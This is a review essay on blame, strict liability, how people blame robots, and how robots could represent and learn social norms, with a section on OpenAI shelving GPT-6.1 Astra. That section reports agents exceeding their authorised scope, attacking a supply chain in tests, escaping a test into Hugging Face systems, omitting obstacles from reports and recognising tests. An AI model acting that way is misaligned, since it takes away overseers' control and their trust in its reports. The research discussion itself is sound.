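Wealthy Western countries also have many rules under which intentions hardly matter. In strict liability cases, for example, a court can hold someone liable with little or no proof of what they intended or knew. If people developed these laws from their own sense of blame, as some scholars suggest, the laws might be evidence that people do blame others based on outcomes.

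Outcome-based blame cannot explain some offences, because they require no harmful outcome. In parts of the United States, a shopkeeper can be guilty of selling alcohol to a minor even if he honestly took the customer for an adult and the bottle stays unopened. In England, a man can be guilty of driving with too much alcohol in his blood even if he gets home safely. These laws punish the conduct regardless of the offender's state of mind.

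Dog bites illustrate the harder case of rules about damage. Many British and American jurisdictions once let an owner off the first time his dog bit someone, on the assumption that he could not have known it was dangerous. Kupfer reports that many have since made owners liable for the first bite as well. An equally unsuspecting owner is now liable for a bite that the old rule would have excused, even though the injury is the same.

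Strict liability is also more selective than blame by outcome would be. It applies to people who keep dangerous animals, make products or run nuclear plants, not to everyone who contributes to an injury. Lawmakers usually say that they want to place the burden of care on whoever can best prevent the harm. They also say that it is hard to prove what someone knew, and that a small fine hardly justifies the cost of finding out. Where a conviction could mean years in prison, the law more often requires proof of a guilty mind. Harvard University's *What really matters* (2009) reports Cushman's suggestion that policymakers ask whether it would be fairer to focus on intent when people cause accidents, and lawmakers' reasons for strict liability are part of the answer.

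It therefore makes more sense to regard strict liability for dog bites as a norm about results, which requires owners to make sure that their dogs bite nobody. This comes close to the circular reading in which every harm is a violation, but it is not circular, because the rule exists before the bite, applies only to certain people and could have been different. The dice game has no such rule. A defender of norms could claim that the unlucky player broke a duty to leave her partner with half the money, but the only evidence of that duty is the punishment it is supposed to explain.

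Liability is also not the same as blame. If a gentle old dog suddenly bites the postman, the neighbours may expect the owner to pay the doctor's bill but think no worse of him. The path model predicts this, because he could not have prevented a bite he had no reason to expect. Researchers could ask people in towns with the old rule and the new one how much the owner is to blame for the first bite. If people blame him more where the law is strict, norms about results affect blame itself, and people sometimes blame a person for harm he could not have prevented. If they only expect him to pay, strict liability determines who pays for an accident and is little evidence of whom people blame.

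## How people blame machines that break norms

When a loose dog knocks a child over, people blame the owner and not the dog, which cannot understand a leash rule. People might treat a machine that makes its own decisions like the dog and blame whoever built or released it, or they might blame the machine itself for breaking a rule, as they would the owner. To find out, researchers write a story in which either a human or a machine does the same thing with the same result, and compare what people say about each.

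Two studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed agents who violated a norm more than agents who conformed to it, which favours the norm view. The difference was similar for humans and machines. In a third study, blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, whichever of them was the machine. Other researchers have found larger differences between humans and machines, mostly in stories where someone dies whatever the agent does.

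### The repair robot in the mine

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first such comparison, from two online experiments with 316 people. The experiments used a trolley dilemma set in a mine. In the version that later studies used, either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" sees a train whose brakes have failed. The train will hit a wall and kill the four miners on board unless the agent switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner who cannot hear it coming. Participants first say whether switching is morally permissible, then learn what the agent did and rate how much blame the agent deserves. Because they state the norm first, they cannot adjust it to fit a judgment of blame they have already made.

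Later evidence is weak for the claim, made in the 2015 paper's subtitle, that people apply different norms to humans and robots. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed 127 of the original answers. They found that 73.5 per cent of participants judged switching permissible for the robot and 65.4 per cent for the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They add that the norms for the two agents were indistinguishable in later American replications.

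The difference in blame has held up better. People blame the robot more than the human for leaving the switch alone, but blame the two about equally for using it. Across a series of studies with over 3,000 Americans, this effect was small on average (*d* = 0.25).

Komatsu and colleagues wanted to know whether the pattern was peculiar to the United States. They expected norms to differ more between countries than blame does, because people everywhere seem to work out causes and intentions in similar ways. Their first experiment gave the mine story to 503 people in Japan. The second gave people in both countries a more gruesome story. In it, the agent can stop the train by opening a chute, but a worker will fall through it and die. The table shows the average blame on a slider from "no blame at all" to "the most blame possible".

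| Story and country | Human intervenes | Robot intervenes | Human refrains | Robot refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, Japan | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Chute, Japan and US | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

Norms differed between the countries in the second experiment. In Japan, 50.6 per cent thought the robot was permitted to open the chute, but only 39.7 per cent thought the human was. Americans judged the two about the same (54.8 per cent for the robot and 56.8 per cent for the human). The extra blame for a robot that refrained did not differ reliably between the countries, although it was not statistically significant among the Americans alone.

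These averages leave out people who refused to treat the robot as a proper target of moral judgment, writing, for example, that it was just a robot or that its designers were to blame. In the second experiment, they made up 18.7 per cent of the Japanese participants and 25.1 per cent of the American participants who read about a robot. Most of them objected to blame. About 18 per cent of participants raised such an objection when they explained their blame, but under 5 per cent did when they explained what the robot was permitted to do. That fits the path model, in which an agent has to meet more conditions to be blamed than to be subject to norms.

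Leaving these people out makes the robot look more blameworthy. Suppose they would all have given it no blame, and that equal shares of them read about each choice. Including them would lower the robot's average for refraining from 23.7 to about 18.6, still above the human's 14.3. But its average for opening the chute would fall from 42.4 to about 33.3, well below the human's 41.2. The finding that people blame robots more is therefore about people who are willing to blame robots at all.

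### Why people might excuse the human

Komatsu and colleagues favour the explanation that people find it easier to imagine and justify a human's decision than a robot's. People can picture the repairman at the switch, unable to bring himself to kill a man, and they partly excuse him. They may find it hard to imagine a robot holding back for that reason. If this is right, people hold both agents to the same norm but accept an excuse only from the human. In the path model, the difference would arise when observers consider the agent's reasons.

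But people may also expect more of a robot. They might think that a machine with no feelings to overcome has a duty to save the larger number, whereas a man is only allowed to. Asking whether the act is permissible cannot rule this out, because someone with that view would answer "permissible" for both agents.

When Komatsu and colleagues looked only at participants who had called intervening permissible and then learned that the agent refrained, they found that the robot received almost 17 points more blame than the human. The gap was nearly the same in both countries. They say that these participants saw refraining as a norm violation, but that doesn't follow, because permission to open a chute is not an obligation to open it. Still, the gap persists among people who gave the same answer about the norm, which is some evidence for the idea of unequal excuses.

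Researchers could test the two explanations by asking people what each agent must do, and by having both agents give the same reason for holding back. If people expect more of robots, they should say more often that the robot must intervene. If they merely fail to think of the robot's reasons, hearing the reason should narrow the gap in blame.

### The robot that polluted the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, used a story without a dilemma. Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or does not. In some versions, a dry season leaves the water badly polluted and many people fall ill. In the others, heavy rain dilutes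 the fertiliser and nobody falls ill. Each of 513 Americans read one of the 12 versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

Participants' blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on what type of agent Jarvis was. Knowledge accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in blame that the other factors did not explain, the type of agent for 4 per cent and the outcome for 0.2 per cent. Ratings of wrongness also depended mainly on knowledge, and were about the same for all three agents. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee, so people can blame an agent without picturing a single human mind.

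Stuart and Kneer expected people to hesitate over whether a robot can know anything, so they also asked participants how much they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it (in quotation marks), had information about it, or was aware of it. Participants did not prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot.

Surprisingly, people blamed the robot less when the villagers fell ill than when they stayed well, whereas they tend to blame humans more for worse outcomes. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. Their preferred explanation is that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible and can answer for it. When nobody falls ill, people have no need to look further and can blame the robot. This is plausible because Meier and colleagues found that blame for one agent reduces blame for another. But Stuart and Kneer did not ask how much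 the farming company or the robot's makers were to blame, so their data do not show whether blame shifted to either of them.

The evidence for the reversal is weak. Stuart and Kneer did not predict it, and only about 43 people read each version. The drop in blame was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = .047) and not significant when it did not (*p* = .078). The evidence that harm affects blame differently for robots than for the other agents is much stronger (*p* < .001), but that difference could exist even if harm had no effect on blame for robots.

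The average could also fall because more readers decide that it makes no sense to blame a robot, even if the rest blame it as much as before. Stuart and Kneer did not exclude people who think this way. Suppose these people answer 1 and everyone else answers 6. If they make up a tenth of readers when nobody is hurt, the average is 5.5. If an outbreak of illness leads three in ten readers to think "but it's only a machine", the average is 4.5. Researchers could check this by looking at how the ratings are distributed and by asking people to explain them, as Komatsu and colleagues did.

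The wording of the question may also matter. Stuart and Kneer, like Cushman, did not say what the blame was for, so when many people fall ill, some participants may think the question is about the illness and want to hold the company responsible for it.

*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports seven experiments in which wording changed the results. At first, participants held both robots and humans more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. The pattern reversed for both when the researchers removed wording that attributed mental states to the agents and clarified the question about responsibility. Participants then attributed more intention and praise for good consequences. The experiments compared good outcomes with bad ones, not harm with a lucky escape, so they do not directly explain the inverse outcome effect. But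 they are a reason to distrust any result that depends on one story and one question. Present evidence makes it reasonable to think that harm adds less to blame for a robot than for a human, but not that harm reduces blame for a robot.

Stuart and Kneer could not confirm the earlier finding that people blame robots more than humans, but the results conflict less than they seem to. In the mine studies, people blamed the robot more only when it refrained from acting, whereas Jarvis, the robot in the fertiliser story, acts. Jarvis also faces no terrible choice that might excuse a human. Finally, the mine studies excluded participants who refused to blame robots, which alone would raise the robot's blame ratings compared with those in the fertiliser story.

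### When the robot gives its reasons

If people blame robots more than humans because they cannot think of the robot's reasons, a robot might reduce that blame by stating its reasons. *The power of justifications to repair human-robot trust, even under moral disagreement* (2025), by Phillips and Malle, which Brown University lists among Malle's publications, makes a related claim in its title, but about trust, which can recover while blame stays the same. A miner might still think the robot should have opened the chute, but be willing to work beside it now that he knows what it considers. To show that reasons reduce blame, researchers would have to measure blame before and after the robot explained itself. They would also need to test a human who gave the same explanation, since reasons might reduce blame equally for both and leave the difference between them unchanged.

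### From one AI to all of them

People may also think worse of machines that did nothing wrong. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had participants read about an assistant at work, either a person or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupts everyone's work. In the other, it downloads ordinary software and nothing goes wrong. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of the same kind, were to do good and bad things, such as disobeying orders by breaking the law. They also rated how much moral concern each deserved.

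In the first study, with 720 people, the sabotage lowered opinions of chatbot assistants and human assistants in general by a similar amount. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants judged "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". The sabotage still lowered their opinion of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but it no longer affected their opinion of humans when Ezal was human. Participants judged Ezal itself less harshly as an AI than as a human.

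Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. People also know many humans, so one saboteur can hardly change their view of humans in general, but they may have little experience of AIs to weigh against one that misbehaves. They might judge an unfamiliar group of people in the same way. Generalizing from one AI to another is sometimes reasonable, because two chatbots may run on the same software.

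Mistakes have a similar effect. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, in which an AI made wrong decisions about government welfare. People generalised from its failure to other AIs more than from one human's failure to other humans.

In both cases, people extend their expectations about one machine's behavior to other machines. Participants in these studies did not have to say that a second chatbot was to blame for what the first one did, and the norm view gives no reason to expect that they would, because the second chatbot has violated no norm. But if people expect it to misbehave, they may be quicker to see a violation when it later does something ambiguous.

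### Imagined robots and real ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from stories. Readers learn that Jarvis knows about the pollution and makes his own decisions, which would be most in doubt after a real accident. Someone harmed by a real system has to guess whether it "knew" anything, and can also see a company's name on the product.

People also judge a machine differently depending on what they hear about its abilities. In *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human*, Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) gave transgressors different backstories and found that people credited robots with more moral knowledge if their backstories included emotions. How people picture a robot may matter less. Komatsu and colleagues showed participants six pictures and asked which robot they had been imagining. Participants' choices were unrelated to their judgments of norms or blame.

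Some researchers have studied blame using real robots. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie lied to college students about how many items they had found in a scavenger hunt. Most of the students held it morally accountable, though less than they would a person and more than they would a vending machine. Many became visibly upset and argued with it, so people's blame of machines is not just a product of questionnaires. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* also had participants talk with a real robot, about dilemmas more ordinary than the life-or-death ones in other studies.

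Robovie's lie did the students little harm, and nobody had to decide whether to blame the robot or the experimenters for a death. The stories can therefore show that people can apply a norm to a machine, and that many will blame it for a violation once they accept that it knew and chose. They are a poor guide to how much blame a particular system will receive after real harm, when its makers, owner and users could be blamed instead. The mine and fertiliser studies also predate the wide use of chatbots, and people who now talk to machines every day may have different ideas of what a machine can know or be expected to do.

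## Building systems that represent and follow norms

A machine's designers have a reason to keep it from breaking norms, whoever people blame when it does. Making good results its only goal won't prevent violations, because the machine will then break a norm whenever doing so makes the expected result even slightly better.

### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a hospital robot has to take an antibiotic from the pharmacy to a patient. The quickest route is the corridor beside the operating theatres, which only people who work there may use. A slower route goes through a ward during its rest hour, when the nurses discourage traffic but do not forbid it. The slowest is a public corridor that the robot may always use.

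The table lists each route's benefit, which covers all the results the designers expect, including the small risk of carrying germs towards the theatres. It also lists the strength of the norm that the robot would break, from 0 for no norm to 1 for the strictest. The last column is the benefit minus ten times the norm's strength. All the numbers are invented.

| Route | Benefit | Strength of the norm broken | Benefit − 10 × strength |
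|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre corridor | 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ward in the rest hour | 8 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Public corridor | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A robot that considers only benefit takes the theatre corridor. One that treats every norm as a fixed prohibition takes the public corridor, so the patient waits longest because of a rule that the nurses consider weak. One that weighs norms by their strength goes through the ward.

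Suppose the robot in the theatre corridor delivers the antibiotic early and nobody catches an infection. On the norm view, the theatre staff will still object. Meier and colleagues found that people blame machines more when the machines violate norms, which supports this prediction. But the blame may be mild when no harm follows, and some staff may direct it at the hospital.

The route of the robot that weighs norms depends on the choice of ten points per unit of strength. With fewer than 3.3 points, it also takes the theatre corridor, and with more than 16.7 it also keeps to the public one. Designers who use weights still have to decide how much delay a norm is worth. They could ask the staff to compare cases, such as disturbing a ward and arriving five minutes late.

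Urgency changes the choice as well. If the patient had sepsis and every benefit were four times as large, the scores would be 31, 29 and 12, and the robot would enter the theatre corridor. That choice is right if the hospital lets emergency traffic through, but then the norm has an exception and its strength should be zero in an emergency. If the hospital means the ban to hold even in emergencies, no fixed weight can represent it, because a large enough benefit will outweigh it.

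Designers might prefer to calculate blame directly. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe a formula, based on work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, that compares what an agent did with an alternative:

blame = δ × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

Here δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was under the agent's action than under the alternative, and *c* is how much more the alternative would have cost. *N* is a number larger than any cost, and a smaller *N* makes cost a better excuse. The agent's blame is the highest value across all the alternatives.

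Suppose using the theatre corridor raises the chance of an infection by 0.002, going through the ward would have reduced the benefit by two points, and *N* is 20. The robot's blame for an infection is then 0.002 × 18/20, or 0.0018. The formula has no term for the hospital's rule, so the robot looks almost blameless. If the designers count the trespass itself as the bad outcome, δ is 1 and blame is 0.9, but then they have added the norm themselves. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that their definition captures at best one of the ways people use the word "blame".

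### What norm competence requires

A robot must have norms before it can weigh them. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) sets out what a machine would need in order to represent and learn human norms. On their account, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that the community follows and demands the conduct, and acts for that reason. A robot that avoids the theatre corridor because the floor is slippery does not comply with the rule, even if it never trespasses, and it would lose its reason to stay out once the floor was dry.

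Norms depend heavily on context. In one study, people described what one is supposed to do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95 per cent of the norms they named applied to only one scene. A hospital robot therefore needs more than a single list of rules. It has to recognise the place, the time, who is present in what role, and its own role.

Malle and colleagues describe two ways a robot could activate the right norms. It could first work out what kind of place it is in and then retrieve the norms for that place. Or it could respond to separate cues without classifying the place, so that a sleeping patient activates a norm of quiet and a closed door activates a norm of knocking. Nobody knows which method people use. In 2019 the researchers thought that the machines of that time could not recognise the relations that define a context. Their advice to keep a robot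 in a setting with few contexts still makes sense for a hospital.

When a robot plans its actions, a prescription gives it a goal, such as delivering an antibiotic, and the strength of the norm determines the goal's priority. A prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal in a certain way, and a permission lets it continue. Checking every possible step against every prohibition could take too much computation, so Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot start from the shorter list of things it is supposed to do in its current context, and ask someone about any goal that is not on the list.

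English has many words for the strength of a norm, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" and from "suggested" to "required". The researchers propose a scale from 0 for prohibited, through 0.5 for optional, to 1 for prescribed. If the strengths in the table measure the distance from the midpoint, going through the ward would be at 0.35 on this scale and entering the theatre corridor at 0.05. The robot needs a separate estimate of how many people follow each norm, because people may go on demanding conduct that fewer and fewer of them practise as a norm dies out.

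Sometimes every available action breaks a norm. Suppose the hospital also requires antibiotics to arrive within ten minutes, a norm with a strength of 0.6, and the public corridor takes fifteen minutes. A robot with fixed prohibitions now has no acceptable route, and if it stands still the drug will also be late. Malle and colleagues would have the robot keep its violations as minor as possible, so it would go through the ward (0.3) rather than the public corridor (0.6) or the theatre corridor (0.9). They cite an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz that also counts how long a violation lasts, so crossing the ward would be a less serious violation than parking in it.

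The robot should also be able to give its reasons. According to Malle and Scheutz in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, moral competence includes a vocabulary for representing norms, judging by them and talking about them. A machine that has only learned to imitate people can report that an action scored best, but it cannot name the norm behind the action or detect that two norms conflicted. With explicit norms, the robot could tell a nurse that it crossed the ward because the ten-minute rule takes priority over the rest-hour rule, and she could dispute that ranking.

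When a system explains a choice by citing norms, the explanation is useful only if those norms actually determined the choice. A language model can write a plausible justification for something it did for other reasons.

### Norms with room for doubt

Someone who enters a library for the first time may see people reading silently, others talking at the checkout desk, and a sign that bans talking, and be unsure what the rule is. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle represent this uncertainty by giving each norm an interval [α, β] between 0 and 1. α is the degree to which the evidence supports the norm, and β is 1 minus the support for its opposite. The gap between them represents the evidence the agent still lacks.

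In one example, the obligation to be quiet in a library has the interval [0.9, 1], which means the agent has strong evidence for it. An obligation to talk has [0, 0.3], which means good evidence against it. A ban on talking has [0.3, 0.6], which means some evidence on both sides. A norm the agent knows nothing about has [0, 1].

The agent updates both ends after each observation:

new value = *p*₁ × old value + *p*₂ × value from the new observation

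The two weights add up to 1, and Sarathy and colleagues do not specify their values. Suppose the delivery robot is learning whether people may walk through the ward during the rest hour, with *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₂ = 0.2. It treats a person walking through as evidence of [1, 1] and a person turning back at the door as evidence of [0, 0].

| Observation | Interval | Centre | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
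| None yet | [0, 1] | 0.50 | 1 |
| A nurse walks through | [0.20, 1] | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A porter walks through | [0.36, 1] | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| A visitor turns back | [0.29, 0.80] | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| A cleaner walks through | [0.43, 0.84] | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The interval's width shrinks by a fifth with each observation, whatever the robot sees, so it depends on the amount of evidence and not on how far people agree. The intervals that Sarathy and colleagues report have the same property. Everyone in their sample said that reading is allowed in a library, and the algorithm arrived at [0.63, 1.0]. Only 42 per cent said that talking is allowed, but the interval for talking, [0.27, 0.64], was equally wide. The centre of the interval, rather than its width, indicates whether a community is divided.

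With fixed weights, later observations also count for more. The same four observations would have given a centre of 0.69 if the visitor had come first and 0.60 if he had come last. This weighting helps the robot keep up when norms change, but it makes the estimate depend on whom the robot saw most recently.

The data came from a survey that Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) describe more fully in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*. They showed 360 people pictures of everyday scenes and asked whether various actions were permitted, prescribed or prohibited there. For the library, people accepted 99 per cent of the actions that an earlier group had listed as permitted in that scene, but only 43 per cent of those listed for other scenes. The algorithm processed the answers of 30 people one by one, and its output approached the average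 answer for each action in each place.

The algorithm therefore learned from people's statements about what is allowed, although both papers present it as a way to learn from observing behaviour. Behaviour is harder to interpret, because a robot that counts everyone who talks in a library as endorsing talking there will mistake a common violation for something permitted.

Misreading the context can do more damage than having too little evidence. Sarathy and colleagues simulated two agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. One always knew which room it was in. The other was unsure near the door and counted what it observed there towards the norms of both rooms. These extra observations made its estimate for talking in the library more certain but less accurate. Its interval, [0.57, 0.78], was narrower than the better-informed agent's but did not include the true value of 0.42.

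### Ways to learn a norm

Signs and spoken instructions are the most direct evidence of a norm, but they are rare and incomplete. Hospital staff can tell a robot not to disturb patients, but the robot still has to infer what disturbs them.

A machine that watches people learns more about what they do than about what they avoid, because people who obey a prohibition usually do nothing an observer could notice. Shared behaviour may also reflect shared tastes. In an example from Malle and colleagues, many people at the beach on a hot day eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. One clue is that people wait even though they would all like to be served immediately.

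*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) treats a norm as an influence that everyone in a setting shares and that acts alongside each person's own desires. On this account, conforming behavior is stronger evidence of a norm when it goes against those desires. Suppose that people join the back of a line with probability 0.9 if there is a norm and 0.2 if there is not. Five people joining the back is then about 1,800 times as likely with a norm as without one, since (0.9/0.2)⁵ ≈ 1,800. Suppose also that people buy ice cream with probability 0.9 if a norm requires it and 0.8 if they merely like it. Five people buying ice cream is only 1.8 times as likely with a norm, since (0.9/0.8)⁵ ≈ 1.8. Both calculations assume that the five people decide independently, and the evidence is much weaker if four of them just copied the first.

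According to Malle and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from behaviour what an agent finds rewarding, cannot by itself separate actions that benefit the individual from those that benefit the community. It may also overlook that norms differ by role. For example, a machine that learned classroom norms mainly from the pupils would classify much of the teacher's normal behaviour as violations.

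People can also teach a machine by approving or disapproving of what it does. Disapproval shows how strong a norm is, since people frown at small breaches and shout at serious ones. But someone has to break the norm first, and a hospital would not want its robot to learn which areas are off limits by entering them. Approval is scarce because people rarely praise others for ordinary compliance, such as standing in line. Disapproval is scarcest in communities where people behave well, and these are the most desirable places to train a robot.

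Malle and colleagues therefore recommend a mixture, in which designers give the robot a starting set of legal, moral and social norms and the robot updates it from instruction, observation and feedback. Malle's group has since worked on combining these methods. Brown University lists among his publications a 2022 paper on learning norms from both instructions and evaluations, and a 2025 paper on how teaching methods and performance affect people's trust in robot learners.

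Groups of machines can also learn from punishing one another. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) argue that "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, can make a system of norms more robust and adaptable. A rule about which hand to eat with might be one. People need to know whether their group will enforce its important rules, but they may seldom see anyone break one. Silly rules give them frequent, easily obtained evidence about enforcement.

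In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues (2022) simulated agents that foraged for berries, some of which were poisonous. The poison's harm was delayed, so the agents had difficulty connecting it with the berries. They learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when other agents punished those who ate them. When the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo, the group did better still, because its members got more practice in enforcing rules.

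A robot that ignored every rule that had no obvious benefit would therefore miss useful evidence about how its community treats violations. However, the studies don't justify keeping any particular silly rule, and may not apply to communities whose members already know how to enforce their norms.

### Preferences and roles

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. In a common method, people choose between two answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer people chose. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should be designed to meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than to satisfy people's preferences. They propose that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards.

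One of their reasons is that people construct preferences from values and reasons, which a record of choices does not contain. Many systems assume that people choose an option *c* with a probability that depends on its expected utility:

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[*U*(*c*)])

A larger β means people choose the best option more reliably. Suppose a man waits in line nine times out of ten and pushes in the other time. With β = 1, the formula implies that waiting is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 points, more to him than pushing in. But he would like to go first, and waits because others expect it. A robot that learned from him that waiting in line is valuable might look for a line to join even in a shop that uses numbered tickets.

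A defender of preferences could add a term to the utility function for following norms. The delivery robot's weighted score does this, so norms and utilities are not strict alternatives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people may have no fixed rate at which they trade one value against another. They suggest representations that leave some pairs of options unranked. A robot built that way would sometimes find no best route and would have to ask which one to take.

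Existing training methods may also be closer to norms than the word "preference" suggests. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), drawing on Zhi-Xuan's work, interprets people's comparisons of answers as judgments of which one better meets the standards for answers of that kind. For example, a person may mark a polite refusal as the better reply without wanting to receive one herself.

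The same paper points out that this evidence doesn't change after developers collect it, so a model keeps following old preferences as the world changes. Standards for a role would become outdated in the same way if a committee wrote them only once. The interval method avoids this by updating continually, but that also gives people more opportunities to corrupt the system.

### When the norms themselves are bad

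Suppose the staff of a hospital routinely serve private patients first and expect one another to do the same. This practice is a norm by any of the usual definitions, and a robot that learns from observation will follow it. Malle and colleagues trust communities to make up for bad teachers, such as those who corrupted the chatbot Tay. That may work when most people teach well, but not when the majority's own norm is unjust. Designers could rule out the practice in the robot's starting set of norms. The researchers say that science would have to identify these norms, but science can tell designers only which norms people hold, not which ones they ought to hold.

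People in the same community may also disagree about norms. If the day nurses all allow deliveries in the rest hour and the night nurses all object, the robot may form an interval centred near 0.5, which describes neither group. It would do better to keep a separate estimate for each shift, if somebody has told it that the shifts differ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let different systems follow different standards, each agreed by the people involved. But someone still has to decide who negotiates these standards, and sleeping patients may have more at stake than anyone who takes part.

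A consequentialist can reply that norms should be judged by what happens to people when a community follows them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this, since they want standards that promote mutual benefit and limit harm. The remaining disagreement is mainly about when to consider consequences. The hospital could consider them when choosing its norms, then have the robot follow those norms without recalculating on every trip. The staff could then predict where the robot will go, and an error in its estimate of the benefit would do less damage.

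This arrangement will fail in unforeseen situations where following the rule does serious harm. People deal with such cases by making exceptions, and a robot could ask a person to approve one whenever the benefit of breaking a norm looked large, though this would sometimes take too long. Norms still seem a good way to decide what a machine may do without asking, while consequences are a better basis for deciding whether a community should change its norms.

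### An agent that exceeded its scope

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become better at finishing difficult work and that it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less prone to stop before completing a task, but it could also carry on without asking the user's permission and use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for reporting its work to the user.

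OpenAI judged the model by what users had authorised as well as by what it achieved, much as the theatre staff would judge the delivery robot. However, the decision to hold the model back does not show how much anyone blamed it. Concern about harm alone might have led to the same decision, because OpenAI's agents had earlier escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

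Jain told reporters that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it persist through obstacles. The delivery robot's designers face the same problem when they decide how many points to subtract for a violation.

Tests of whether models stay within their authorised scope can rank the same two models in opposite orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time when run without its usual safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of these runs, compared with 6.3 per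 cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models may have behaved differently because they recognised the simulation, but GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour in the first test did not predict its behaviour in the second.

In some runs, GPT-6 Astra identified an action as out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The first reason replaces the norm with a guess about the outcome. The second treats everything unlisted as permitted, although in some tests the institute had told the model that anything not listed was out of scope. Malle and colleagues' advice to ask about any goal outside the agent's duties is meant for this kind of case.

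OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. Incomplete reports make it especially hard to judge an agent by its norms, because the people who gave it a task may have no other way to find out whether it stayed within its limits.

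## Testing language models on norms and blame

The tests of OpenAI's agents measured what models did when they had limits to respect. Other researchers describe everyday conduct to a language model and ask it for a judgment, much as psychologists do with people. "Blame" in these studies means the verdict a model produces, which need not involve any disapproval. The newest models studied came out in early 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so the evidence is somewhat dated.

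### Recognising everyday norms

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as reading in church or laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the team asked models to predict the average ratings. In May 2025, GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the participants. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0 per cent.

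The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict an average while the participants gave their own opinions. Each scenario had about 40 ratings and a typical standard error of 0.32, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical participant would miss the average by about 1.6 points, however well she knew what other people thought. Strimling and colleagues argue that a rating of appropriateness is an estimate of a shared standard. That is partly true, but asking people to guess the average too would be fairer.

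The models also made similar mistakes, so consulting several of them would not remove the errors. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but the average human rating was 6.4, perhaps because people were thinking of Bibles and hymn books.

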